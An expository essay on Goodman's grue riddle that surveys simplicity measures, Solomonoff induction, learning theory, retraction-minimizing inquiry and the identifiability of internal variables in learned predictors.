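How simple a theory looks depends on the language it is written in, because anyone can shorten a theory by inventing a symbol. Suppose a theory has two laws, A = 0 and B = 0, where A and B are long expressions. Define Ξ as A² + B². Squares are never negative, so Ξ is zero exactly when both laws hold, and the theory becomes "Ξ = 0". Scorzato regards this as a general form of Goodman's trick, since any theory that fits the data looks simple in some language.

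He blocks the trick by counting what can be measured as part of a theory. He defines a model as a set of assumptions, the results that follow from them, and a list of basic quantities assumed to be directly measurable, each to a stated precision. Two formulations of a model are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and agree on what people can measure, how precisely, and with what outcomes. If I restated physics with the length of my own foot as the unit, the logic would be unchanged but the measurements would be much worse, so the two formulations would not be equivalent.

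The epistemic complexity C of a model M is then the length of its assumptions P in the shortest equivalent formulation M′, in any language:

C(M) = min length P(M′), over all M′ equivalent to M

This resembles Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on a choice of language, except that here the limits on measurement restrict which formulations count. "Ξ = 0" generally does not count, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with the required precision.

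A grue speaker might leave the instruments unchanged and coin a single symbol for her whole hypothesis about emeralds. The definition seems to prevent this as well, because the assumptions must include everything needed to derive the predicted readings. She therefore has to state what her symbol implies about wavelengths and dates, which adds back the length she tried to save.

Scorzato prefers one model to another if it is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and clearly better in at least one of these ways. On the last day of 2035, the green and grue hypotheses are equally accurate about everything anyone has measured. The grue hypothesis is more complex, so Scorzato rules it out.

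He needs complexity as well as convexity because a rule that allowed only convex quantities would exclude the wave function of a quark, which physicists rely on but cannot measure. It would also permit a crude law with a long list of exceptions, such as "All emeralds are green except the next one from this mine, which is blue". Every colour in that law is convex, but the length of its list counts against it.

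He also applies this to a satirical German conspiracy theory that the city of Bielefeld does not exist. On this theory, anyone who claims to have lived there must be lying or deceived, so no testimony can refute it. The theory requires an exception to the ordinary assumption that people seldom lie, but a believer can hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, and asserting that Ξ-people seldom lie. That sentence is as short as the ordinary one. But to use the new term everywhere without losing accuracy, every survey on any subject would have to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld, and no such records exist, just as none exist for the emeralds in the drawer.

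### Whether the argument assumes its physics

The split error box is a prediction about a measurement at the start of 2036. It follows from current physics, which implies that an instrument that tracks wavelength in 2035 will keep tracking it. But before t, every reading of wavelength is equally a reading of the grue number, because the two are the same for every stone examined so far. Past readings therefore don't show which of the two the gemologist's instrument will track after t.

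We are confident that it will follow wavelength because light and glass behaved the same way on every earlier date, but this is an induction of the kind in dispute. Scorzato acknowledges relying on current physical laws here. Using measurement to justify the expectation of green emeralds would therefore be circular, as with the argument from evolution.

But he does not offer that justification. He thinks that asking why a chosen theory is likely to succeed returns us to Hume's problem, which he does not expect anyone to solve. He aims to state the rule scientists already follow when they discard theories that fit the data. He treats the value of short assumptions as a working hypothesis, to be judged by how well the rule matches the choices scientists agree on. A counterexample would be a theory that scientists agree to reject but the rule allows, or one they agree to keep but the rule excludes.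 He reports that none has appeared. The case studies he cites, on topics from gravitation to machine learning, are his own, so others still need to test the claim.

As a description of scientific practice, the proposal is more precise than a general preference for natural kinds, and it identifies a real obstacle to using grue in a laboratory. It also explains why adopting grue consistently would take so much work, since it would require new instruments and new records for everything anyone examines. Its weakness is practical, because nobody can search all equivalent formulations of a theory for the shortest, so scientists have to estimate complexity from the formulation they already use. Scorzato accepts this, arguing that a radical rewriting would be impractical and would probably not make a theory much shorter. But a grue speaker has no such established formulation to start from, and her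 estimate might well be different.

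## Simplicity and description length

"Grue" seems to need a longer definition than "green", because explaining it requires mentioning a date. Scientists often reject a theory for being needlessly complicated, so perhaps the extra length is what counts against the grue hypothesis. Testing this idea requires a measure of length, usually description length in bits (binary digits), and a rule for turning length into probability, usually halving the prior probability for each extra bit.

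### What a date costs

The next 100 years contain about 36,525 days, so specifying one of them takes log₂ 36,525, or about 15.2, bits. If we ignore the few other words it needs, the grue hypothesis is 15.2 bits longer than "All emeralds are green", so its prior is smaller by a factor of about 36,525. Both hypotheses fit every stone examined before t, so the odds of 36,525 to 1 in favour of green will still hold on the last day of 2035.

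These odds are against a switch on one particular date. There is a grue-like hypothesis for every day of the century, each with 1/36,525 of the prior of all-green, so together they are as probable as all-green. A penalty for the date alone therefore leaves an even chance, at the start of the century, that a switch will come at some point during it. Suppose the words "if first examined before" and "otherwise blue" together add ten bits to the description. The odds against any switch during the century then rise to 1,024 to 1.

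In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", with t at 1 January 2036 as before, "All emeralds are grue" needs no date. Saying that all emeralds are green means saying that they are grue if first examined before 1 January 2036 and bleen otherwise, which adds 15.2 bits. Describing a switch from green to blue in 2050 takes two dates, because emeralds would be grue until 2036, bleen from 2036 to 2050, and grue again after that.

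| Hypothesis about emeralds | Bits for dates, green and blue basic | Bits for dates, grue and bleen basic |
|---|---|---|
| Green whenever first examined | 0 | 15.2 |
| Blue if first examined from 2036 on | 15.2 | 0 |
| Blue if first examined from 2050 on | 15.2 | 30.3 |

By the same rule, the advantage is reversed for the grue speaker, who gives odds of 36,525 to 1 that the first emerald of 2036 will be blue. If it is green, her choice of words has led to one very bad prediction, but she recovers at once. The green emerald rules out her favourite hypothesis, and of those that remain, all-green needs one date and every later switch needs two. She now prefers all-green to a switch on any given later date by 36,525 to 1, just as we do.

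An English speaker will want to add 15.2 bits to the description length of "grue" for the date implicit in it. A grue speaker can argue that the same date is implicit in "green", and the four definitions support both arguments equally.

### One symbol for a whole theory

Scorzato's trick, which merged two laws into the single equation "Ξ = 0", works for any number of laws, so one could write all of physics that way. Scorzato notes that several people had already seen this, including the physicist Richard Feynman in the 1960s. For the grue hypothesis, Ξ can be the number of emeralds that are not grue.

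The trick also defeats some measures of simplicity that don't count symbols. Some philosophers prefer theories that postulate fewer types of entity, but one can always define a single type that includes all the others. Others object to ad hoc assumptions, which are added only to reconcile a theory with conflicting data. If the theory's only assumption is "Ξ = 0", it has no separate ad hoc part to object to.

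A sensible reply is that the meaning of Ξ has to count towards the length. Scorzato does this by restricting the allowed languages, and computer scientists do it by requiring a description that a machine can run.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. If 1 stands for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, a million green emeralds in a row have low complexity, because the short program "print 1 a million times" produces the whole sequence. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself, because most sequences can't be compressed much. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the sequences of n bits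 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

The program has to contain everything the machine needs, so "Ξ = 0" is no use unless the machine can already compute Ξ. Dates also no longer all take the same number of bits to specify. The first day of a century takes fewer bits than an ordinary Tuesday in the middle of one.

The length still depends on the programming language. But if P and Q are two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that

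|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every piece of data x,

where K_P(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in P, and K_Q(x) the same in Q. This is the invariance theorem, and the proof is short. Somebody writes a translator in Q that can run any program written in P. Putting the translator in front of the shortest P program gives a Q program for the same data, and the translator's length does not depend on the data. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator.

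For green and grue, the translator only has to swap the two colour words from t onwards, which takes one date and a few other instructions, perhaps 30 bits. That is negligible for a theory that takes millions of bits to state, but the green and grue hypotheses differ by only 15.2 bits. Changing languages made one of them 15.2 bits longer and the other 15.2 bits shorter, and the theorem permits both changes.

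Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why agreement "up to a constant" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The data's complexities in two languages, each divided by the length of the data, converge if we fix the languages and let the data grow, but the complexities can differ by any amount if we fix the data and then choose the languages. The gemologist of December 2035 is in the second case, since she has one finite notebook and has to decide which language to trust.

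### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff, who was trying to improve on Carnap's inductive logic, turned description length into a method of prediction. Take a general-purpose computer that reads its program one bit at a time and prints bits that it never takes back. Choose the program by tossing a coin. A given program of length L comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so one that is ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as likely. The probability Q(σ) that the output begins with the sequence σ is then

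Q(σ) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ,

where the sum covers every program that prints σ, and stops reading there. To predict the next bit after σ, divide the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one. For instance, the probability that the next emerald is green is Q(σ1) / Q(σ).

The method therefore predicts the next bit by combining the outputs of every program that has printed the right sequence so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It never settles on a single hypothesis. "Print 1 forever" and "print 1 until day n, then 0" both contribute as long as emeralds have been green and day n has not arrived.

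In 1978 Solomonoff published a theorem that impressed people. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, states it for any "effective" source of data, which is roughly one whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. If the data come from such a source, the predictor's total expected error over an infinite series of predictions is finite and at most −log₂ w, where w is the weight the predictor assigned to that source in advance.

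The error here is the extra logarithmic loss compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if p was 1/2, ten bits if it was 1/1,024, and zero if it was 1. A similar bound holds for each individual sequence as well as on average. If the predictor mixes several hypotheses and one of them has weight w, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The mixture therefore loses at most −log₂ w bits more than the hypothesis does, however long the sequence is.

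### How much error, and when

The case of the grue speaker shows that this helps little with the riddle. Suppose she considers only two hypotheses, all-green and all-grue, and favors all-grue at odds of 36,525 to 1, but emeralds are in fact always green. She then gives the true hypothesis a weight of 1/36,526, so her total loss is at most 15.2 bits.

- Until t she loses nothing, because both hypotheses predict green.
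- At t she gives green a probability of 1/36,526 and loses 15.2 bits.
- Afterwards she loses nothing, because all-grue is dead.

She has kept exactly within the bound, and she was wrong the one time green and grue disagreed. If the date in her vocabulary were 2136, she would lose the same 15.2 bits a hundred years later. Anyone who checked her record before t would find it perfect.

The bound limits how often a predictor can go badly wrong. If emeralds are always green, the predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives green a probability of one half or less. A predictor that gives all-green a weight of 1/36,526 can therefore make this error at most fifteen times. If its language were so unsuitable that all-green took 1,000 bits to describe, it could make the error up to a thousand times. The theorem doesn't determine when these errors happen.

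Sterkenburg describes a constant bound on total error as a fairly strong kind of convergence, because many results that limit the error of each individual prediction cannot guarantee a finite total. But a person who wants to know about the first emerald of 2036 needs a limit on the error of that particular prediction, which the theorem does not provide.

She also cannot assume that two such predictors will agree. If the data come from a computable process, both will almost certainly converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other. In 2016 Sterkenburg wrote that any two of them converge as the data grow. He withdrew this as a general claim in a later paper, because he found that for each pair there are sequences on which the two never come to agree.

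### Whether this justifies Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Solomonoff's theorem seems to prove that this preference leads to the truth, because his predictor favours sequences with short descriptions and is reliable whenever an effective source produces the data.

Sterkenburg argues that this proof is circular, using a result that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. They showed that Solomonoff's predictors, one for each universal machine, are exactly the Bayesian predictors that spread an effective prior over all effective sources. Choosing a machine is therefore the same thing as choosing a prior. The two steps of the argument can then be restated:

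1. Solomonoff's predictors assume that the data come from an effective source.
2. They are reliable if the data come from an effective source.

Put this way, the conclusion adds nothing to its assumptions. It is also not special, because any Bayesian who gives positive weight to each hypothesis in a countable list is reliable if one of them is true. This includes the grue speaker, whose list has two hypotheses. She strongly expects an emerald to be blue in 2036, but she is still reliable in this sense because one green stone would correct her.

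This seems right, and it shows where the appeal to simplicity goes wrong. The bound on total error comes from giving the truth some weight, and description length matters only because it sets how much. Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine on which to base the definition. He eventually decided that choosing a machine was an unavoidable and subjective way of putting in prior information.

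In 2016 Sterkenburg thought the theory might have a better use. It is hard to see why nature should be limited to what computers can calculate, but any prediction method people design surely is. If so, Solomonoff's predictor might do about as well as any method we could have, which would be a good reason to use it whether or not the world is simple.

His 2026 paper argues that this fails as well, because of an argument that Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence in which the next stone is blue whenever the predictor gives green a probability above a half, and green otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor loses at least one bit every day forever. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's predictor does learn every computable pattern, but it is not computable.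 One can only approximate its forecasts, without knowing how close the approximations are. A program that stops at some point and issues a forecast is itself a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it too.

Sterkenburg points out a problem with treating the theory as an ideal for real systems to approximate, as its defenders often do. Given a suitable choice of machine and of limits on running time, any computable method counts as an approximation, including one that expects blue emeralds in 2036. He also reports a dilemma that Neth raised in 2023. Defenders answer the complaint that nobody can compute the predictor by offering approximations, and the complaint that it depends on the machine by saying that different machines agree in the long run. Approximations need not agree in the long run, so defenders cannot give both answers.

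Sterkenburg recommends asking which inductive bias a learner has and which data suit it, instead of looking for a universal method. He gives the same advice about neural networks, even those with a measured bias towards compressible rules.

### Why vocabulary matters less in large problems

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, helps show how much "grue" matters. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he separates two questions about the length of hypotheses: how fast it grows as the subject becomes more complicated, and how much the choice of words adds to it.

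Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe a stone. A simple kind of rule picks out the green stones by requiring some features, forbidding others and ignoring the rest. There are 3²⁰ such rules, so specifying one takes about 32 bits. A rule with no pattern has to list a colour for each of the 2²⁰ possible kinds of stone, which takes 1,048,576 bits. If an awkward vocabulary made every description ten times as long, the simple rule would need 320 bits, still far fewer than the patternless rule. With 30 features, the simple rule takes about 48 bits and the patternless one about a billion.

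A factor of ten is also pessimistic. A speaker whose language has only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" and "blue" once and use them from then on, so she pays a fixed cost and not a multiple. Aaronson compares her to a programmer whose language has no multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. The programmer can recover multiplication from it:

xy = [F(x, y) + F(x, x) − 33x + y] / 2

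For 3 times 4, this gives (62 + 57 − 99 + 4) / 2 = 12. A sensible programmer would write this line once and then not think about F again.

The exception is a language that cannot express something, or can express it only at enormous length. To somebody who had never heard of differential equations, Newton's mechanics would be a huge table of precomputed results, no simpler than the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Aaronson regards this as an objective gap in the person's mathematics, not an effect of vocabulary. The green and grue languages don't have this problem, because each can define the other's words in a line.

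Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect", which fades as problems get bigger. This is a good reason not to worry that odd vocabulary could make a large subject unlearnable. But he admits that the choice of words could still affect a prediction about the colour of emeralds. That problem is about as small as a problem can be, and the two hypotheses differ only in the overhead. He thinks the remaining question, why "green" fits the world's regularities, is about the world and can't be answered by analysing language.

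### Measuring a class of rules

Another approach measures the whole class of rules that a learner considers. It comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, Gilbert Harman brought it into philosophy in his Nicod lectures, and he and Sanjeev Kulkarni developed it in a 2007 book.

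Suppose a learner draws m cases at random and picks any rule from her class that fits them all. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits all m draws with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the class has N rules, the chance that at least one such rule fits all the draws is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. For emeralds, let the class contain the all-green rule and, for each day of the century, a rule that switches from green to blue on that day, which makes 36,526 rules. About 1,500 stones are then enough for the learner to be 99% sure of picking a rule that is right on at least 99% of stones.

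The calculation uses only the number of rules, not their wording, so the grue speaker gets the same answer. But the 1,500 stones have to come from the same distribution as the stones the learner will be tested on, which here covers the whole century, and the gemologist's stones all come from before 2036. Aaronson considers this assumption the most serious drawback of the theory. It fits a student who revises for an exam using last year's questions, but not a physicist who predicts a kind of phenomenon that nobody has observed.

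Classes with infinitely many rules need a different measure, and the standard one is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of cases if, for every possible labelling of them, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. In the emerald example, a case is the day somebody first examines a stone, and the labels are green and blue.

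- The class whose only rule is all-green has dimension 0, because it can label a day in only one way.
- All-green together with a switch to blue on any date has dimension 1. It can label a single day either way, but with two days it can never make the earlier one blue and the later one green.
- If we add all-blue and switches from blue to green, the dimension is 2. With three days, the class still cannot produce green, blue, green.
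- The class of all 1,024 rules for Goodman's ten extra days has dimension 10.

The number of cases a learner needs grows with the VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, there is some distribution of cases for which no finite sample is enough. This makes precise the point that a learner needs an inductive bias.

But a learner who prefers classes with a small VC dimension must still choose between one that contains all-green and another that contains all-grue. The class whose only rule is all-green has dimension 0, and so does the class whose only rule is all-grue. More generally, swapping green and blue from t onwards in every rule of a class does not change how many labellings each set of days has, so the dimension stays the same. Unlike description length, VC dimension does not depend on the choice of language, but this is because it measures something that green and grue have in common.

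### Counting changes of mind

Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, asks which policy is best for someone who wants to reach the truth in the end and dislikes retracting her claims. He assumes no prior, no measure of simplicity and no random sampling. Someone examines emeralds one after another, and exactly one of infinitely many hypotheses is true. Either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some position in the sequence and blue from then on, with one hypothesis for each position.

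Schulte makes three demands on a policy:

- It must be reliable, which means that it eventually settles on the true hypothesis, whichever that is.
- It must not be needlessly slow. He shows that this rules out waiting, so at every stage the policy has to put forward a hypothesis that it might stick to for ever.
- Among policies that meet the first two demands, its largest possible number of retractions must be as small as possible.

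An inquirer who follows the natural policy projects green until a blue emerald turns up. If none ever does, she has nothing to retract. If the hundredth emerald is blue, she retracts once and then knows the answer for certain.

Suppose that after seeing ten green emeralds, someone conjectures that emeralds from the hundredth on will be blue. If the hundredth is green, she must retract that conjecture, and she must eventually project green to reach the truth if all emeralds are green. A blue emerald may then appear and force a second retraction. Schulte and Kevin Kelly proved that only the natural policy meets all three demands.

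Schulte recommends projecting green because no finite number of green emeralds proves that all are green, but a single blue one proves which switch has occurred. The same reasoning supports a form of Occam's razor. A physicist should say that a particle does not exist until an experiment detects it, because she will then have to change her mind at most once. What evidence can prove or refute does not depend on language, so Schulte's recommendation is the same in every language. A grue speaker who faces the same list of hypotheses should project what we call green, even though she needs a longer sentence to say so.

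Schulte's criteria improve on counting bits, but what they recommend depends on which hypotheses are candidates. If there is a single fixed date t and the only candidates are all-green and all-grue, the criteria do not favour green. Someone who projects either hypothesis before t may have to retract it at t, and only someone who waits can be sure of avoiding a retraction.

The philosopher David Chart went further and constructed a list of hypotheses for which Schulte's criteria recommend "All emeralds are grue" even when every emerald observed so far has been green. He used predicates he called "gruegr", which apply to emeralds that are green up to some point, blue for a while, and then green for good. A simple list of this kind shows how the result can arise. On one hypothesis, emeralds turn blue for good in 2036. On each of the others, they turn blue in 2036 and then green for good at a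 different later date. The list also includes all-green, as the case in which the blue period has zero length.

In the grue speaker's words, the hypotheses are that emeralds are always grue, or that they are grue up to some date and bleen from then on. This is Schulte's riddle with "grue" in place of "green", except that every switch comes at t or later. Someone who starts with all-grue retracts at most once, when the first green emerald after t settles which hypothesis is true. Someone who starts with all-green may have to retract at t and again when the blue period ends.

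In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepted that Chart's construction was correct and took it as proof that his own method has no bias towards green. He held that evidence supports a hypothesis only as one member of a set of alternatives. He had taken his alternatives from Goodman's writings, without claiming that they were better than others, and he treated which hypotheses should be included as a separate problem.

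Schulte can reasonably divide the work this way, and his method is a good guide for anyone who already has a list. But on the last day of 2035, every stone in the gemologist's notebook fits both his list and the one with the blue periods. Under his method, she should expect a green emerald if she starts from his list and a blue one if she starts from the other.

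## What a grue-like concept is in a learned predictor

A learned predictor also starts from a list of hypotheses, which are all the rules that some setting of its parameters would produce. A neural network has no basic words, so the question of whether it starts from "green" or "grue" doesn't apply. We can instead ask what it outputs for stones outside its training data and which quantities it computes to produce those outputs. It could differ from us in either respect.

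In predictive gerrymandering, named after the drawing of oddly shaped electoral districts, a learned concept agrees with the human one on all data so far but differs on later cases. Those cases reveal the difference because the predictor gets them wrong. In representational gerrymandering, the outputs agree with ours, but the predictor's internal variables group things differently from our concepts. Testing more cases won't reveal this, since the outputs still match. Someone has to probe the internal variables by training a small classifier to read a property from them, or alter one and see what happens to the output.

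### A classifier with and without a clock

Suppose a program receives the wavelength of the light a stone reflects and answers 1 or 0. Its training stones all come from before t, and are labeled 1 if green and 0 if blue. These labels are equally correct for "green" and "grue".

This program cannot compute grue. Two emeralds that reflect light at 530 nanometres give it the same input, so it outputs the same answer for both, even if people first examined one in 2030 and the other in 2040. The correct output for grue is 1 for the first emerald and 0 for the second.

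Now give the program the date of first examination as well, and let it compute three quantities:

- s is 1 if the wavelength is above 500 nanometres, and otherwise 0.
- c is 1 if the date is t or later, and otherwise 0.
- b is 1 if s and c are both 1, and otherwise 0.

The answer is s + pc + qb, where training sets the numbers p and q.

| Stone | s | c | b | Answer if p = 0, q = 0 | Answer if p = 1, q = −2 |
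|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, before t | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, before t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, from t on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, from t on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first setting computes green and the second computes grue. Both c and b are 0 for every training stone, so p and q don't affect the answers for those stones. The usual way of fitting a network changes each number according to its effect on the error, so it would leave p and q at their starting values.

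Training often includes a penalty on large numbers, which would push p and q towards 0 and so favour green. But whether the penalty favours green depends on how the designer records the date. Suppose an input e is 1 before t and 0 afterwards, and the program calls a stone green if its wavelength plus ae + k is above zero. In training e is always 1, so only the sum of a and k matters, and a sum of −500 separates green from blue. If the penalty is on the squares of a and k, it favours −250 for each. From t on, the term with a disappears, the cutoff drops to 250 nanometres, and the program calls every sapphire green, which is not grue but is still predictive gerrymandering.

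A program can also track time without receiving a date. *Law without law* (2017) describes a test that reports whether the last bit in an observer's record is 1, but gives the opposite answer once the record's length exceeds some large number N. The length serves the same purpose as a date. Similarly, a program that counted the stones it had seen could reverse its answers after the millionth stone.

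### Cameras, suppliers and years

Any input that was constant in training and changes afterwards can serve as t. If every training photograph came from one camera, the rule "green with the old camera, blue with the new one" fits them all. A supplier code could serve the same purpose. For a program that learns from text, the input could be whether the text mentions the year 2037.

There can be many such switches. If ten yes-or-no inputs never varied in training, then training covered only one of their 1,024 combinations, and the program's rule for the other 1,023 could be anything. The switch might also be a pattern that has no name. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's problem with features that deep networks respond to but people find incomprehensible.

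The owner of the program can vary the camera early, by buying a second one in 2034 and adding its photographs to the training data. She cannot collect stones from 2040 in advance, but she can enter 2040 as the date for a stone from 2030 and see whether the answer changes. This test shows how the program will behave after t, while there is still time to correct it, but not what colour emeralds will be. To call a changed answer a mistake, she must already expect emeralds to stay green. To run the test at all, she must have thought of changing the date rather than something else.

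### The same answers from different variables

Suppose two programs both receive wavelength and date. Program A computes s and outputs it. Program B computes r, which is 1 for grue stones and 0 for bleen ones, along with c, and answers 1 if exactly one of r and c is 1. B's answer equals s for all four kinds of stone in the table. B will therefore be right about every stone in 2040, although none of its internal variables stands for green.

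A probe can miss this. Before t, r equals s for every stone, so a probe trained on real stones would read "green" from r without error, then be wrong every time after t. The riddle therefore applies to the probe too. Adding stones with false dates helps again, because once the probe's training data includes all four kinds of stone, no weighted sum of r and c with a cutoff picks out green. A more direct test is to change c inside program B while holding r fixed, which flips the answer, whereas program A has no such variable to change.

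*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) writes a predictor as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input into internal variables and g turns those into an output. Its general condition is that the predictor's behaviour determines a property of h exactly when every permitted pair of h and g with that behaviour has the property. Behaviour doesn't determine most interesting properties, because h can include any extra quantity that g doesn't use. If program A also computed r but didn't use it, a probe would find grue there, though it had no effect on any answer. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but one has to alter the variable to find out whether the program uses it.

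Program B's odd variables do no harm while people use only its answers. But if someone builds a sorting machine that reads r as meaning green, the machine will start making mistakes in 2036. Representational gerrymandering in one program will then have caused predictive gerrymandering in another.

A mere renaming of variables is neither kind. One network may store green in its fourth unit and another in its seventeenth with the sign reversed. *DSReg* (2026) counts this as full recovery of the original variables, since each learned variable matches one of them up to order and sign. A list of labels made before t would still be correct after it. No label can correct r in this way, because translating r into green also requires c. (A grue speaker will object that translating s into grue requires c too. That is true, but both kinds of gerrymandering are departures from human concepts, and the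 definitions don't imply that those concepts are the better ones.)

### No free lunch

As with Goodman's marbles, more training data from before t would not have settled p and q. Muhlstein (2020) gives a one-line proof in *The Relativity of Induction* that this is always so. For any finite record and any describable prediction, some hypothesis fits both, because one can describe the record and then the prediction.

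The no-free-lunch theorem concerns a learner's expected performance when nothing favours one pattern over another. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions of it in the 1990s. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with oatmeal that may or may not be tasty on each of three mornings.

1. There are eight possible histories. A learning algorithm guesses each morning from what happened on the earlier ones, which allows 128 different algorithms.
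2. Every one of the 128 guesses perfectly in exactly one history and is wrong every time in exactly one other. It makes one mistake in three of the remaining histories and two mistakes in the other three.
3. So if all eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2.

In the version for classifiers, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on cases outside its training data, averaged uniformly over all possible labelings.

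Wolpert took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, would then be no better justified than choosing the one that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this reading because a uniform average, like equal priors for all sequences of emeralds, rules out learning from the start, and Wolpert gives no good reason to adopt such an average. They keep the weaker claim that any algorithm whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias.

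They add that many standard algorithms take a model as a second input, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. Given a model, some methods are provably better than others. One standard method picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. With N rules and n randomly drawn examples, the expected error of the rule it picks exceeds that of the best rule by at most √(ln N / 2n). For the 36,526 rules about switch dates and 1,500 stones, this is about 0.06. Picking the rule with the most training errors instead leads towards the worst rule in the set.

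This is a convincing answer to Wolpert, but it gives no reason to prefer green to grue. If the model contains both rules, neither makes any errors on the training data, and the method picks one arbitrarily. The guarantee, like the PAC calculation, also requires training and test cases to come from the same source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification. They note that it is hard even to separate the method from the model in deep networks, so nobody may have written down a set of rules that a critic could inspect.

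### Variables that observation cannot identify

While the no-free-lunch theorem concerns predictions, another theorem concerns internal variables and holds even if the learner has unlimited data and predicts perfectly. Suppose two latent variables, the colour and size of a stone, determine a photograph, and a learner has to recover them as separate variables from many photographs. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can do this for every possible way of producing the photographs without some further bias or information.

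In the simplest case, colour z₁ and size z₂ are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The probability density of (z₁, z₂) depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normals, as they would be after a rotation by any other angle. The original pair can be recovered as z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. A model that stores u₁ and u₂ and converts them back before drawing the photograph will therefore produce the same photographs with the same frequencies. But it has no variable for colour alone. If a stone of size 1 changes in colour from −1 to 1, u₁ rises from 0 to 1.41 and u₂ falls from 1.41 to 0.

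The theorem covers any two or more independent variables whose joint distribution has a density. The proof replaces each variable with its percentile, converts the percentiles to standard normal values, rotates those, and reverses the first two steps. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, and each depends on all the old ones.

The argument closely resembles Goodman's symmetry argument:

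| Goodman's argument | Latent variables |
|---|---|
| Green and blue are definable from grue, bleen and t, and the other way round. | Each pair is computable from the other by a rotation. |
| A formal test favours whichever pair the speaker takes as basic. | Both pairs have the same distribution and yield the same photographs, so a test of either cannot separate them. |
| No neutral fact settles which pair is basic. | The learner has only the photographs. |
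| No formal test separates projectible predicates from unprojectible ones. | No method can tell from the photographs alone which pair produced them. |

The third premises differ most. Locatello and colleagues assume that one pair did produce the photographs, but that the learner has no access to this fact. Goodman's argument needs the stronger claim that there is no such fact. The theorem also goes further than Goodman in one respect, because no photograph will ever show which pair is the right one, whereas the first emerald of 2036 will rule out either all-green or all-grue. The theorem is therefore about representational gerrymandering, while the emeralds are a case of predictive gerrymandering.

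### What restores identifiability

One solution is to assume that the latent variables are not normally distributed. If colour and size are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, their possible values fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. At the corner where u₁ reaches its maximum of 1.41, u₂ can only be 0, so the rotated variables are not independent. According to the review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), this assumption solved a problem with linear models that statisticians had known about since at least the 1950s.

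It is not enough if the photograph may depend on the latent variables in any nonlinear way, because the percentile trick also works on a square. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) reports that Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had shown in 1999 that such a problem has infinitely many solutions with no simple relation to one another. Later work adds assumptions of several kinds:

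- **Extra observations.** The learner also sees a time, a source or a class label, as *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (2024) describes, and the latent variables are independent once that is known.
- **Sparse connections.** *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) needs no extra observations but restricts which latent variables influence which parts of what the learner sees.
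- **Interventions.** Something changes the distribution of the latent variables, a line of work that *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) summarizes.

Two mines show how an extra observation helps in the linear case. Colour has a variance of 4 and size a variance of 1 in the first mine, and both variances are 1 in the second. The 45-degree pair is uncorrelated in the second mine but has a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the first. Only colour and size, up to order, sign and scale, are uncorrelated in both. A change of supplier during training therefore helps to identify the variables, although the same change could act as a hidden switch if it came after training.

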